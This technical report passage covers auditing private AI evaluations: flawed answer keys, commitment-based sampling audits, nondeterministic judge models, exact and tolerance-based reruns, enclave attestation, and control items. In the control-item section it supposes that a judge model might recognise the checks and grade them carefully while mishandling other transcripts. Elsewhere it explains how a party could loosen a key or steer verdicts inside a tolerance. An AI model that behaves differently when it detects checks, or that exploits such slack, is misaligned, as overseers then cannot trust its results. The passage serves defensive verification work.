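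Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, then examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain. Most of the faulty answers they classified were simply wrong, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. One question concerned a method of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The original key gave a rate below 1 because of small rounding differences between hardware operations, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

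Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Seven models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions where the repair changed the problem or the answer, and 8 to 12 points on the whole test. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up about a quarter of the test. These figures may overstate the damage, because disagreement between the models and the key helped decide which questions needed repair, so the repairs were likely to raise the models' scores. The team also works at Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the seven.

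### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

*Humanity's Last Exam* rejected any question that leading models could answer. This kept the test hard, but it also favored questions with wrong reference answers, since a model that solves such a question is marked wrong.

Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong answers and models solve 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, 950 have correct answers, and the filter keeps the 190 of those that models don't solve. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong answers. These now make up about 50 of the 240 remaining questions, or 21%, and the human reviewers have to find them.

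An evaluator testing for rare and dangerous skills has the same reason to discard questions that ordinary models can answer, so it should recheck the answers after choosing the questions.

### How wrong answers move the score

Let p be the share of questions that the model truly gets right, and e the share of reference answers that are wrong. If the model's right and wrong answers are spread evenly over the test, and the grader follows the key exactly, the score is:

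score = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e × m

Here m is the chance that a wrong reply matches a wrong reference answer, which is usually close to zero for free-form answers. If m is zero and 10% of the key is wrong, a model that answers 65% of the questions correctly scores 0.65 × 0.9 = 58.5%. It loses marks for about 26 of its 260 correct answers and ends with about 234, so the restrictions don't apply to it.

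On a multiple-choice test with four options, m is about one third, and the same model scores 59.7%. If the evaluator used a language model to help draft its key, m could be higher. If m were 60%, the rate at which the models in Kim and colleagues' study shared wrong answers, the score would be 60.6%. The model would then face the restrictions, partly because it shares the key's mistakes.

The next table assumes that m is zero. It shows how many questions a model must truly get right, on average, to reach 240 marks:

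| Wrong reference answers | Share of the key | Right answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 243 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 247 |
| 20 | 5% | 253 |
| 40 | 10% | 267 |
| 80 | 20% | 300 |
| 120 | 30% | 343 |

If 42% of the reference answers were wrong, even a perfect model would score only 58%.

Errors in an answer key affect rankings much less than thresholds, because each error lowers every strong model's score by about the same amount. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues tested ranked in the same order before and after the repairs, although their scores rose by up to 12 points. An agreement that restricts any model scoring above 60% depends on the score itself.

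With a pass line at 60%, about 1% of the reference answers can be wrong, or 2% at most. Ten wrong reference answers lower the score of a model near the threshold by six marks on average. The inconclusive band from 234 to 246 also allows six marks for the judge's random errors. Four wrong reference answers lower the score by between two and three marks on average.

The parties could instead lower the threshold to match the errors, but repairing the key is safer because setting the new threshold requires knowing the error rate precisely. If an auditor checked 100 of the 400 answers and found 10 wrong, the true share of wrong answers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%. The corrected threshold would then lie between about 200 and 226 marks.

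### Honest mistakes and a bent key

Honest mistakes in the answer key mostly lower the score. In the 400-question case, that helps the owner and hurts the evaluator, so the evaluator has good reason to look for mistakes. On a test of quality or safety, where the owner wants a high score, the same mistakes would hurt the owner, who has no way to find them.

An evaluator who wants to inflate a model's score has to make wrong replies pass, and arbitrary wrong answers in the key won't do that. The evaluator could write a criterion so loose that almost any reply meets it, use a test program that checks very little, or enter as correct the mistake they expect the model to make.

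Suppose the secret model answers 230 of 400 questions correctly and the evaluator wants to add 10 marks. The model gets 42.5% of the questions wrong, so loosening the grading of 24 random questions would add about 10 marks. If the evaluator has tried the questions on the owner's public models, it can guess which ones the secret model will fail, and loosening 12 well-chosen questions, or 3% of the key, may be enough. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro found weak tests in more than 3% of tasks without anyone suspecting fraud, so the evaluator could easily pass off its changes as carelessness.

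### Opening a random sample to an auditor

Rajore and colleagues propose an audit for private tests. If the auditor trusts the test's owner, it can simply request some random questions and check them. An evaluator who might cheat could hand over good answers in place of the real ones, so their full procedure uses commitments, the cryptographic locked boxes that the parties already use to fix the test in advance. In the 400-question case it would run as follows:

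1. The evaluator makes a separate commitment to each question with its answer, and gives all 400 commitments to the auditor and the model's owner. With a single commitment to the whole file, it could not open a few questions without opening them all.
2. The auditor picks 100 numbers between 1 and 400 at random.
3. The evaluator hands over the keys to those 100 boxes. It cannot change what is inside them.
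4. The auditor checks each question and answer, and approves the answer key only if all 100 are sound.
5. On the day of the test, the enclave receives all 400 questions and answers with the keys to their boxes. It stops if anything fails to match the commitments that the owner holds.

Step 5 keeps the evaluator from showing the auditor a good answer key and then using a bad one in the test. Without an enclave, the evaluator would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

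The guarantee follows from one line of arithmetic. If a share α of the answers is right, a randomly chosen answer is right with probability α, and κ of them are all right with probability:

α^κ

If 95% of a key's answers are right (α = 0.95), the chance that 100 sampled answers (κ = 100) are all right is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. So if all 100 sampled answers are right, the auditor can declare that at least 95% of the key is right, and a worse key would get this verdict at most 0.6% of the time. The chance that an approved key is bad is a different number, because it also depends on how carefully the evaluator worked.

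The formula treats the draws as independent, as if the auditor could pick the same question twice. Drawing 100 different questions out of 400 is more likely to catch a bad key. A key with 21 wrong answers, just under 95% right, would pass 0.2% of the time, and an evaluator who loosened 12 questions would go undetected 3% of the time.

For a 60% threshold, though, the 95% guarantee is too weak, because it allows 20 wrong answers in the key, and a model near the threshold would lose 12 marks as a result. To rule out a key that is less than 98% right, with the same 0.6% risk, the auditor would have to open about 172 of the 400 questions, or about 255 for 99%.

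The rule is also hard on honest evaluators, because it rejects a key for a single mistake in the sample. The parties could allow a few:

| Wrong answers among the 400 | Chance of approval if the sample must be clean | Chance of approval if it may contain two mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 95% |
| 8 | 10% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 40 | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

If the audit allows two mistakes, a good key usually passes and a key with 10% wrong answers almost never does. The auditor should still reject a key if someone appears to have loosened even one criterion on purpose.

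If the key fails, the evaluator has to correct the whole key, commit to it again and have it checked on a new sample. Correcting only the opened questions would leave any mistakes in the rest, and 10 mistakes in a sample of 100 suggest about 30 more among the other 300.

### The price of the audit

The auditor learns 100 questions and answers, and Rajore and colleagues note that their method works only if the evaluator accepts this. The evaluator could write 500 questions, let the auditor open 100 at random and use the other 400 for the test. If 20 of the 500 answers were wrong, the audit would miss all of them about 1% of the time. The evaluator has to write 100 extra questions, but the auditor never sees one that counts toward the score.

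With this arrangement, the owner could also examine the opened questions. It has the strongest motive to find a loosened criterion, and it can't train the model on the questions before the test if it has committed to its weights. But it would learn the style of the evaluator's questions, which could help it prepare for later tests. It would also have no reason to report mistakes that lower the model's score, so a neutral auditor would still have to look for those.

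The arithmetic holds only if the auditor recognizes every mistake it sees. If it catches only half of them, a key with 5% wrong answers has about an 8% chance of passing a clean-sample audit instead of 0.6%. Three engineers reviewed each task for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but the later audit found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks that passed their review.

An audit can also leave out the most important check. In *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, annotators examined 150 of 959 items and found a problem in one. The project had fixed the sample in advance by ranking hashes of the items, so nobody could pick convenient ones. But the annotators assumed the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts followed the intended design. If an audit of a dangerous-skills test assumed its answers were correct, it would miss every wrong one.

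### Running reference models on the questions

Rajore and colleagues also suggest the enclave could run an audit program on the whole key and release only the program's output. One such program would have several strong public models answer all 400 questions, and would flag each question where the models agree with one another but not with the key.

When a model is confident in an answer that the key rejects, the key may be wrong. Zhai and colleagues compared how sure each model was with how often the key marked it right on the questions they repaired. GPT-5.2's error on this measure fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, which suggests that it had often been confident in good answers that the old key rejected. The organizers of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of questions from a workshop, had five models attempt each question. If no model solved a question, they returned it to its author.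 Many authors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. Others found mistakes by writing out their solutions in full, which any evaluator can do.

People still have to check the items a model flags. *RealCompanion* (2026) tests how well models understand people from long conversations. A model that had not helped build the test reviewed all 1,533 items and raised serious questions about 443 of them. People read samples of the flagged items and confirmed a defect in half to three quarters, depending on the group. The model's first instructions had described part of the data wrongly, and correcting them removed more than 600 flags.

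The same project also checked the written reasons behind its reference replies. People confirmed 34 of 40 flags and found nothing wrong in 50 unflagged items. By the same arithmetic as in the sampling audit, the error rate among unflagged items could still be up to about 6%. At that rate, if reference models flagged 80 of the 400 questions, as many as 19 of the other 320 could have wrong answers.

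Models will not flag a mistake in the key that they also make, and such shared mistakes are most likely if the evaluator used a model to write the key. Models also find strict keys more easily than loose ones, because a reply that passes too easily causes no disagreement. The enclave could find loose criteria by marking replies against the wrong questions. If a reply about protein purification passes the rubric for a question about storage temperatures, that rubric accepts almost anything. This test would not expose a key that lists one particular wrong answer as correct, so someone who knows the subject has to read at least a sample of the key.

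The evaluator can look for mistakes in its answer key by running open-weight models on its own machines before it signs anything. Repeating the check inside the enclave lets the secret model's owner see that it took place. The program could give both sides the number of flagged questions but give the list only to the evaluator. The list would reveal nothing about the secret model, because only public models had answered. If the secret model is much stronger than the public ones, it may be the only one whose answers would expose some of the mistakes. But using its answers to flag questions would show the evaluator where it disagrees with the key.

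### Reviewers who answer without seeing the key

A reviewer who sees the reference answer may accept it too readily. To avoid this, *HEART-Bench* (2026), a multiple-choice test of whether models choose as a given character would, had three outside experts answer 176 questions with the key hidden. All three chose the reference answer on 157 questions (89.2%), and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert then reviewed those 19 and approved them all.

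In a test with factual answers, disagreements like these would need a check against the literature or an experiment, not just a fourth opinion. Zhai and colleagues could not settle 689 questions, more than a quarter of their test, because experts disagreed or the answer depended on assumptions the question left open. An evaluator should drop such questions from a test with legal consequences, even if it believes its answer is right.

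Blind answering is slow when the questions are hard. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. At three hours each, one reviewer would need 300 hours for a sample of 100 questions and 1,200 hours for all 400. The reviewers would never see the secret model's replies, but they would need the same clearances as a human grading panel and could remember the questions afterwards.

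### Publishing the key after the test retires

Once the evaluator stops using the questions, it can open all 400 commitments publicly. They would then prove who wrote any deliberately wrong answer and when, which should deter an evaluator that cares about its reputation. Outsiders would also find honest mistakes, but finding them can take a long time. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and published its audit 18 months later. After a similar delay, a model's owner might have lived with the restrictions for more than a year.

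The evaluator may never be able to publish the answers to questions about dangerous skills, since they could help someone acquire those skills. It could instead open the commitments to a regulator or to experts from several governments. Either way, the agreement has to state what happens when these reviewers find mistakes in the answers.

Correcting the score would also require the model's replies to the faulty questions. The enclave could store these replies encrypted so that neither side can open them alone. If it deletes them, the parties can only work out a range for the true score. With a reported score of 234 and 30 faulty questions, the true score could be anywhere from 204 to 264.

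## Whether grading can be rerun with the same result

If the model's owner disputes a score of 243, the simplest check is to have the same grader mark the same 400 replies again. A fixed program would return the same 400 verdicts, but a judge model may not. Opponents of judge models consider this decisive, arguing that if the second run gives 238, neither total is a sound basis for restrictions. Supporters reply that the differences have a few known causes, which engineers can remove if they accept somewhat slower grading. The evidence on the causes favors the supporters, but a judge that gives the same verdicts every time can still decide close cases arbitrarily.

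A rerun of the grading must use the secret model's saved replies. If the model were run on the test again, it would generate new replies, and the total score could change even with a perfect grader.

### How a rounding error becomes a verdict

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software that runs the model then picks a token, usually with some randomness. The parties can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the token with the highest score. Or they can keep the randomness but make it repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the choice of token, and the scores can also change between runs.

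Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different totals.

Suppose that the judge is marking the reply about the protein stuck to a column. One criterion forbids any step that would undo the effect of the salt, and the reply suggests diluting the sample afterwards. The judge has written "The later dilution is", and two words lead the list for the next position. "Harmless" has a score of 12.4. The score for "harmful" is the sum of 12.3 and four contributions of 0.04, and the computer keeps three digits after each addition:

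| Order of addition | What happens | Score for "harmful" | Next word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large number first | 12.3 + 0.04 = 12.34, which rounds back to 12.3 all four times | 12.3 | harmless | Pass |
| Small numbers first | The four small numbers make 0.16, and 12.3 + 0.16 = 12.46, which rounds to 12.5 | 12.5 | harmful | Fail |

Chips keep about seven significant digits while adding, but many models store the results in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three. Cases where rounding could change the chosen token are rare at any one position, but a judge's reply contains hundreds of positions.

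One changed word also affects everything after it, because the model generates each word from the text so far. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through a small Llama model, then ran them again on a server handling several requests at once. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference, most pairs of outputs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

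### Why the order of additions changes

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one graphics chip and got identical results every time. Results that differ between runs are often explained by the chip doing thousands of additions at once and adding the results in whatever order they finish, but that explanation is mostly wrong.

The main cause of differing results is variation in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together to save time. The software splits long sums into pieces to keep the whole chip busy, and the best split depends on the batch size. On a public service, that size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, so two identical requests can have their sums computed in different orders.

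*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested this with unmodified serving software. Changing the number of other requests in the batch usually changed the scores for the first one, but changing the text of those requests never did. With the batch size and everything else fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except with some models compressed to whole numbers, which use a routine that adds results in the order they arrive. The parties should note this exception when they choose a judge. The same compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results with one routine and unrepeatable results with another.

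Different chips and software versions also change the sums. In Cankaya's tests, two cards of the same type from different cloud providers gave identical results, and so did two neighboring versions of NVIDIA's CUDA software. But between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, the model's internal values differed by 1% to 5%. Number format and compression had the largest effects, followed by the software for the model's attention step and then the type of chip. Batch size mattered less than these, but unlike them it can vary from minute to minute on an otherwise unchanged server.

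Judges that reason at length before deciding are more likely to give a different result when rerun. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change the model's accuracy.

### One question asked 1,000 times

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

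Both answers are correct, and a judge that varied only in this way would give the same verdict 1,000 times. There are therefore fewer different verdicts than different texts, although a change in a judge's reasoning can also change the verdict, as with the diluted sample.

The lab then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. On one graphics chip, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

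### Repeatable serving in 2026

Two of the most widely used open programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted batch-invariant routines. SGLang's developers announced theirs in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode, depending on the workload. The loss rose to 56% when only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, because the slow routines had to process all eleven.

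Much of the work in 2026 tries to avoid that slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server write at full speed, then replay the text in blocks of fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. The server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch and rewrites the rest. When one request in eleven needed a repeatable answer, this method produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode and 931 with no guarantee of repeatability. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant matrix multiplication can take up to 36 times as long as the ordinary kind, and instead pads batches to keep their shape constant. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims that the batch-invariant routines it wrote for its V4 models add minimal overhead.

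The feature is available, but a given server may not use it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault-free vLLM run in which batching alone changed the output at the 30th token.

Repeatable arithmetic is not enough. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the program around it must also supply the same input each time, and that this program decides how to split a prompt and which saved work to reuse. This matters for a judge because its instructions are the same for all 400 replies, so serving software will usually process them once and cache the result. When Zhang and colleagues interrupted the loading of such a cache on vLLM, the software still listed the unwritten parts as ready, and in all 10 runs the next user's request produced an output that named the previous user. A private test can avoid such faults by turning off reuse and processing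 the instructions afresh for every reply.

### One examination at a time

An enclave that runs a single test has no other customers, so changing traffic can't make the results vary. The program can keep the batch size the same on every run by sending the judge one reply at a time, or fixed groups of replies in a fixed order. The parties may therefore not need batch-invariant routines.

Making the grading repeatable slows it down, but with 400 replies that hardly matters. Gond and colleagues' server, running a model with 8 billion parameters and ordinary routines, generated 845 tokens per second for ten simultaneous requests, or about 85 for each. At 85 tokens per second, a judge that writes 300 tokens about each reply would finish all 400 in about 24 minutes. A much larger judge could take several hours, which is still far less than the weeks the parties may need to agree on the software.

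The enclave's graphics chip would run in confidential mode, which encrypts data traveling between the main processor and the graphics chip. The graphics chip decrypts the data before it computes, so the mode should not change the order of additions. The parties can check this by having the judge mark a few hundred public replies with the mode on and off, using the same type of chip and the same software, and comparing hashes of the scores. If the hashes differ, a rerun has to use confidential mode too.

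### How unstable a judge can be

Repeating a run exactly shows what the judge did, but not how easily the verdict could have been different. In the dilution example, a program that always adds the large number first will pass the reply every time, but it might fail the same reply if the instructions were worded slightly differently.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured a related kind of instability by having a judge, Llama-3.1-70B, score replies from 1 to 5 and also compare the same replies in pairs. The scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of cases. The comparisons also contradicted each other in 15.2% of small groups of replies, for example when the judge preferred the first reply to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third.

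These figures don't measure how often a judge changes its verdict when asked the same thing twice. They also overstate the problem for a pass-or-fail test, because they count as a conflict any pair in which the judge gave both replies the same score and then preferred one. A five-point scale produces many of these ties. Wang and colleagues reduced the conflicts to 14.9% by using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of taking only the most likely score.

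The program in the enclave could similarly read the probabilities that the judge assigns to "pass" and "fail", and count the replies for which they are nearly equal. Before they sign, the parties should also measure how often verdicts change for their own judge and kind of question. They could have the judge mark 1,000 public replies twice with different seeds, and a third time with reworded instructions. If 2% of the verdicts changed, the true rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%.

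### What a 2% flip rate does to the score

Suppose that the judge changes 2% of its verdicts between two runs. On 400 replies, that is 8 verdicts on average. Some go from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, so they partly cancel out. If the flips are independent, the standard deviation of the change in the total is:

√(400 × 0.02) = 2.8 marks, or about 0.7 percentage points

Whether this matters depends on how close the first total is to the threshold of 240:

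| First total | Chance that a rerun lands on the other side of 240 |
|---|---|
| 239 or 240 | about 43% |
| 236 or 243 | about 11% |
| 233 or 246 | about 1% |
| 229 or 250 | under 0.1% |

Flips of this kind would not change the outcome for a total of 300 or 180. If the parties have already agreed to treat totals from 234 to 246 as inconclusive and send them to human experts, that range also covers nearly all the disputes that random flips could cause.

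The calculation fails if the flips share a cause. A new software version might make the judge slightly more lenient on every doubtful reply, and then the changes would add up instead of canceling.

A party that can ask for unlimited reruns has an advantage even if verdicts flip independently. Suppose the judge always passes 235 replies, always fails 149 and decides the other 16 as if by tossing a coin. Two runs then differ on 8 verdicts on average, which is the 2% rate, and the average total is 243 passes. A single run falls below 240 only about 4% of the time, but there is about a one in three chance that at least one of ten runs does. The agreement should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and state which total counts.

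Taking the majority verdict of several runs makes grading more repeatable for some of these replies. If the judge passes a reply 90% of the time, two single runs disagree about it 18% of the time, but two majorities of five runs disagree less than 2% of the time. If the judge passes a reply half the time, two majorities still disagree half the time, however many runs each one uses.

### Reproducing every bit

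The strict remedy is to repeat the computation exactly and accept no difference at all. Cankaya lists what a checker has to know in order to do this:

- the type of graphics chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed form that ran
- how the software divided the model among several chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at every step.

The checker also needs the sampling settings and the seed. An enclave makes most of what the checker needs easy to supply, because the attestation can cover the weights, the software and the settings, and the agreed program fixes the batch size.

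The original run can hash one set of values, from the model's last layer at the last token of a long text, and the checker can compare that hash instead of every intermediate number. Those values depend on nearly everything computed before them, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the whole computation was the same. The hashes either match or they don't, and a party cannot blame a mismatch on rounding.

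The rerun does not need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several NVIDIA chips round numbers. It exactly reproduced all 71 million values checked in one part of Qwen3 4B. The program is slow, imitates only NVIDIA's hardware, and has not been extended to the mixture-of-experts designs that most leading models use. Another approach is to make different chips produce the same results. The routines in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA chips for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation.

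### Accepting small differences

The looser remedy is a tolerance test, which accepts a rerun if its differences are no larger than rounding would cause. The best-known one comes from Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. Applied to the judge's text, it works like this:

1. The original run saves the judge's text and the seed.
2. The checker feeds the whole text through a trusted copy of the judge in one pass. Reading a finished text is several times faster than writing it.
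3. At each position, the checker uses the seed to recreate the random number that the software added to each token's score, and finds the token it would have chosen.
4. It calculates the gap between the total for that token and the total for the saved token. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero.
5. It averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds what honest runs on approved equipment produce.

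More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. After 300 tokens, the test could distinguish a judge-sized model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version of the test, which compares condensed records of the model's internal values, detected the 4-bit copy after 2 tokens.

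For the 400-question test, a judge that writes 300 tokens per reply produces 120,000 tokens, more than enough to show that somebody had swapped the judge for a cheaper copy. But Karvonen and colleagues note that a check on 5,000 to 10,000 tokens verifies the batch as a whole, not each text in it. In a close case, the dispute is about a few individual verdicts.

The test becomes weaker as the checker accepts a wider range of equipment. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from different types of chip, their standard score for one of the three models could no longer detect a fault that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps did detect it.

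### What a tolerance lets through

A forger who changed only the verdict word in 12 replies would alter 12 of the 120,000 tokens, or 0.01%. That is a hundredth of the rate of that simulated fault and would barely change the average. The checker therefore has to set a separate, strict limit on the gap at each verdict word.

Even under a strict limit, close cases can go either way. In the dilution example, "harmful" scored 12.5 in one order of addition and "harmless" scored 12.4, so a test that tolerates a gap of 0.1 accepts either word, and so either verdict. Chance splits such cases about evenly between passes and fails, but a cheater can make them all passes or all fails. With 235 firm passes and 16 close cases, a party that could choose the result of every close case could produce any total from 235 to 251, and every verdict would pass the check.

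A cheater could also steer the judge's reasoning before it reaches the verdict. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives a way to measure how much freedom a check leaves for this. If the check would accept any of n tokens at some position, the choice among them carries at most log₂(n) bits, and the bits add up over the text. For example, if 6 positions in a 300-token judgment each allow two tokens, the cheater has 6 bits of freedom, or about 64 acceptable versions of the judgment, and only one of them has to end in the verdict the cheater wants.

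The number format affects how much tampering can pass as rounding error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tested small malicious changes to a model's internal values and found that with bfloat16 they fell within or near the range of ordinary rounding errors. It recommends float32, which has about seven digits of precision, as the minimum for checks of this kind. It also notes that such an attack would be hard to carry out while a model is running. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) checks a random tenth of training steps without revealing which ones, and from this calculates a limit on the total deviation that could go undetected.

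Nobody should be able to steer the output inside a working enclave, because the attested program picks every token. The room for cheating matters if someone has broken the chip's protection, which is when a party would most want a rerun. Cankaya argues for exact reproduction because statistical checks can limit how much a cheater hides but cannot reduce that amount to zero.

For a test with a legal threshold, the parties should plan for exact reproduction, since a private enclave lets them fix the chip, the software and the batch size before the first question. If the rerun has to use different equipment, they should use a tolerance test instead, and the agreement should treat every reply whose verdict lies within the tolerance as undecided, regardless of its verdict in the first run.

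## Checking the grading without showing the transcripts

Suppose that a rerun reproduces a score of 243 to the last bit. The owner of the secret model may still object, because the score depends on three separate claims:

- The agreed grader did the marking.
- It marked the secret model's real replies against the committed answer key.
- Its verdicts are right.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. Someone can replace the agreed judge with another that marks accurately. The agreed judge can mark replies that someone has altered. It can also mark the real replies but get one in ten wrong, and an exact rerun will repeat those mistakes. Reading the 400 transcripts would settle most disputes, but they contain the evaluator's questions and the owner's outputs, which neither side will show the other.

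### What a signed report covers

The chip's attestation lists the hashes of the software and files that the enclave loaded, which is good evidence that it loaded the agreed grader. To show what the grader marked, the program inside the enclave must also commit to the replies, the answer key and the 400 verdicts, and include those commitments in the signed report. Anyone who later opens a saved reply can then check that it is the one the grader received.

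The hashes describe the software only as it was at the start. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in a common machine-learning library can overwrite a model's weights after the chip has measured them, or make the enclave run a different model from the one requested. This risk applies to a private test because the enclave may also run code from the model's owner. If that code could write to the memory that holds the verdicts, it could change them without changing the attestation.

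Their system, EVOLVE, ties each output to the operation that produced it. If the operation were grading, it would work like this:

1. Before the test, a compiler tool rewrites the program so that almost every write to memory goes through a small monitor. So does every jump to a function whose address the program works out as it runs.
2. The verifier requests the grading operation. The monitor stores the input and authorizes only that operation.
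3. While the grader runs, the monitor checks each write. Only the grader may write to the area that holds the output, and nothing may change the input or the monitor's own records. The monitor blocks forbidden writes and records the attempt.
4. The chip signs a report that binds the input and output to four flags. The flags show that the grader started, that it finished, that no forbidden write occurred and that no forbidden jump occurred. The verifier accepts the result only if all four are set.

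Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on small classifiers running on an ordinary processor, the largest of which was 29 megabytes. Requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, and 3.73 times as long in the worst case. That slowdown would probably be acceptable for a short fixed-rule grader, but someone would have to rewrite the grader to run without an operating system, as the prototype requires.

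This approach does not yet work with a judge model, because the model runs on a graphics chip, where the monitor cannot detect writes, and NVIDIA's drivers need an operating system. The formal proofs behind EVOLVE also cover only the monitor's individual checks, not the whole monitor.

### When someone can open the machine

All attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. Anyone who extracts that key can sign a report about software that never ran. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from what EVOLVE protects against, and so do most systems of this kind.

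Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine the case where the attacker is a state. They consider secure testing inside an enclave "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. Like Harack and colleagues, they point to the physical weakness of NVIDIA's confidential mode, but they are more concerned that AI chips have not been exposed to real attackers for long enough to justify confidence in them. They write that if existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair, secure testing between states could be several years away.

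In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack in which a device that cost less than $1,000 to build reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to recover signing keys from Intel's enclaves, showing that an attacker does not need a state's budget.

Someone who breaks the chip's security can forge the score or copy the answer key or the weights. A check that doesn't depend on the chip can expose a forged score, but no check can undo a leak. The parties therefore still need guards around the machine, however they verify the score.

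### Control items

To find out whether the verdicts are right without opening the real transcripts, the parties can mix in control items, which are transcripts with a verdict agreed in advance. If a grader errs on a share p of transcripts, the chance that it marks n randomly chosen controls correctly is:

chance of a clean result = (1 − p)^n

A grader that is wrong on 10% of transcripts gets 40 controls right with a probability of 0.9^40, or 1.5%.

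The formula assumes that the grader treats controls like any other transcript. If it can recognize them, it can mark them carefully and do as it likes with the rest. A judge model might do this without anyone intending it. It could mark text from familiar public models well and still misjudge the secret model's style, so replies from public models make poor controls. The secret model should write the control replies itself:

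1. The evaluator writes spare questions of the same kind and difficulty as the real ones. The 100 questions that an auditor opened to check the answer key would do, since they no longer count toward the score.
2. Inside the enclave, the secret model answers the spare questions in the same run as the 400 real ones, in random order and with the same instructions.
3. The enclave releases a random selection of the spare replies to a panel with experts from both sides. The panel settles a verdict on each one before the grading starts.
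4. The grader receives one transcript at a time, with no number or label, and the controls fall at random positions.
5. The enclave compares the grader's verdicts on the controls with the panel's and releases the number of mistakes. The controls do not count toward the score.

The panel has to keep the difficult replies, and a third expert should settle any that are disputed. Experts from opposing sides will agree quickly on clear cases and may want to drop the rest. That would leave 40 easy controls, and a grader could grade all of them correctly and still do badly on the borderline replies that decide a close score.

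Even a good judge makes mistakes, so the parties have to decide how many to allow. A judge that errs on 2.5% of transcripts has only a 36% chance of getting all 40 controls right. If the parties allow two mistakes, that judge passes 92% of the time, but a judge that errs on 10% passes 22% of the time. Forty controls are too few to tell the two apart reliably. With 200 controls and ten permitted mistakes, the judge with the 2.5% error rate passes about 99% of the time and the one with the 10% error rate less than 1%. If each control gets three 15-minute readings, the panel would need 30 hours for 40 controls and 150 hours for 200.

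Errors that run in one direction are harder to catch. If the secret model has 228 right answers, a grader that passes 12 of its 172 wrong ones brings it to the threshold of 240 while misgrading only 3% of the test. If half of the 40 controls are wrong answers, that grader has a 24% chance of marking all 20 wrong, as it should. If all 40 are wrong answers, the chance falls to about 6%, but the controls no longer show whether the grader fails right answers, which is what the evaluator worries about.

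Controls of this kind don't work when the evaluator's own staff do the marking, as in the August 2026 pilot. The staff know which questions an auditor has opened, so they would recognize every control. The parties can avoid this problem by waiting until the staff have marked all the transcripts before choosing which ones to check.

### Opening a random sample of transcripts

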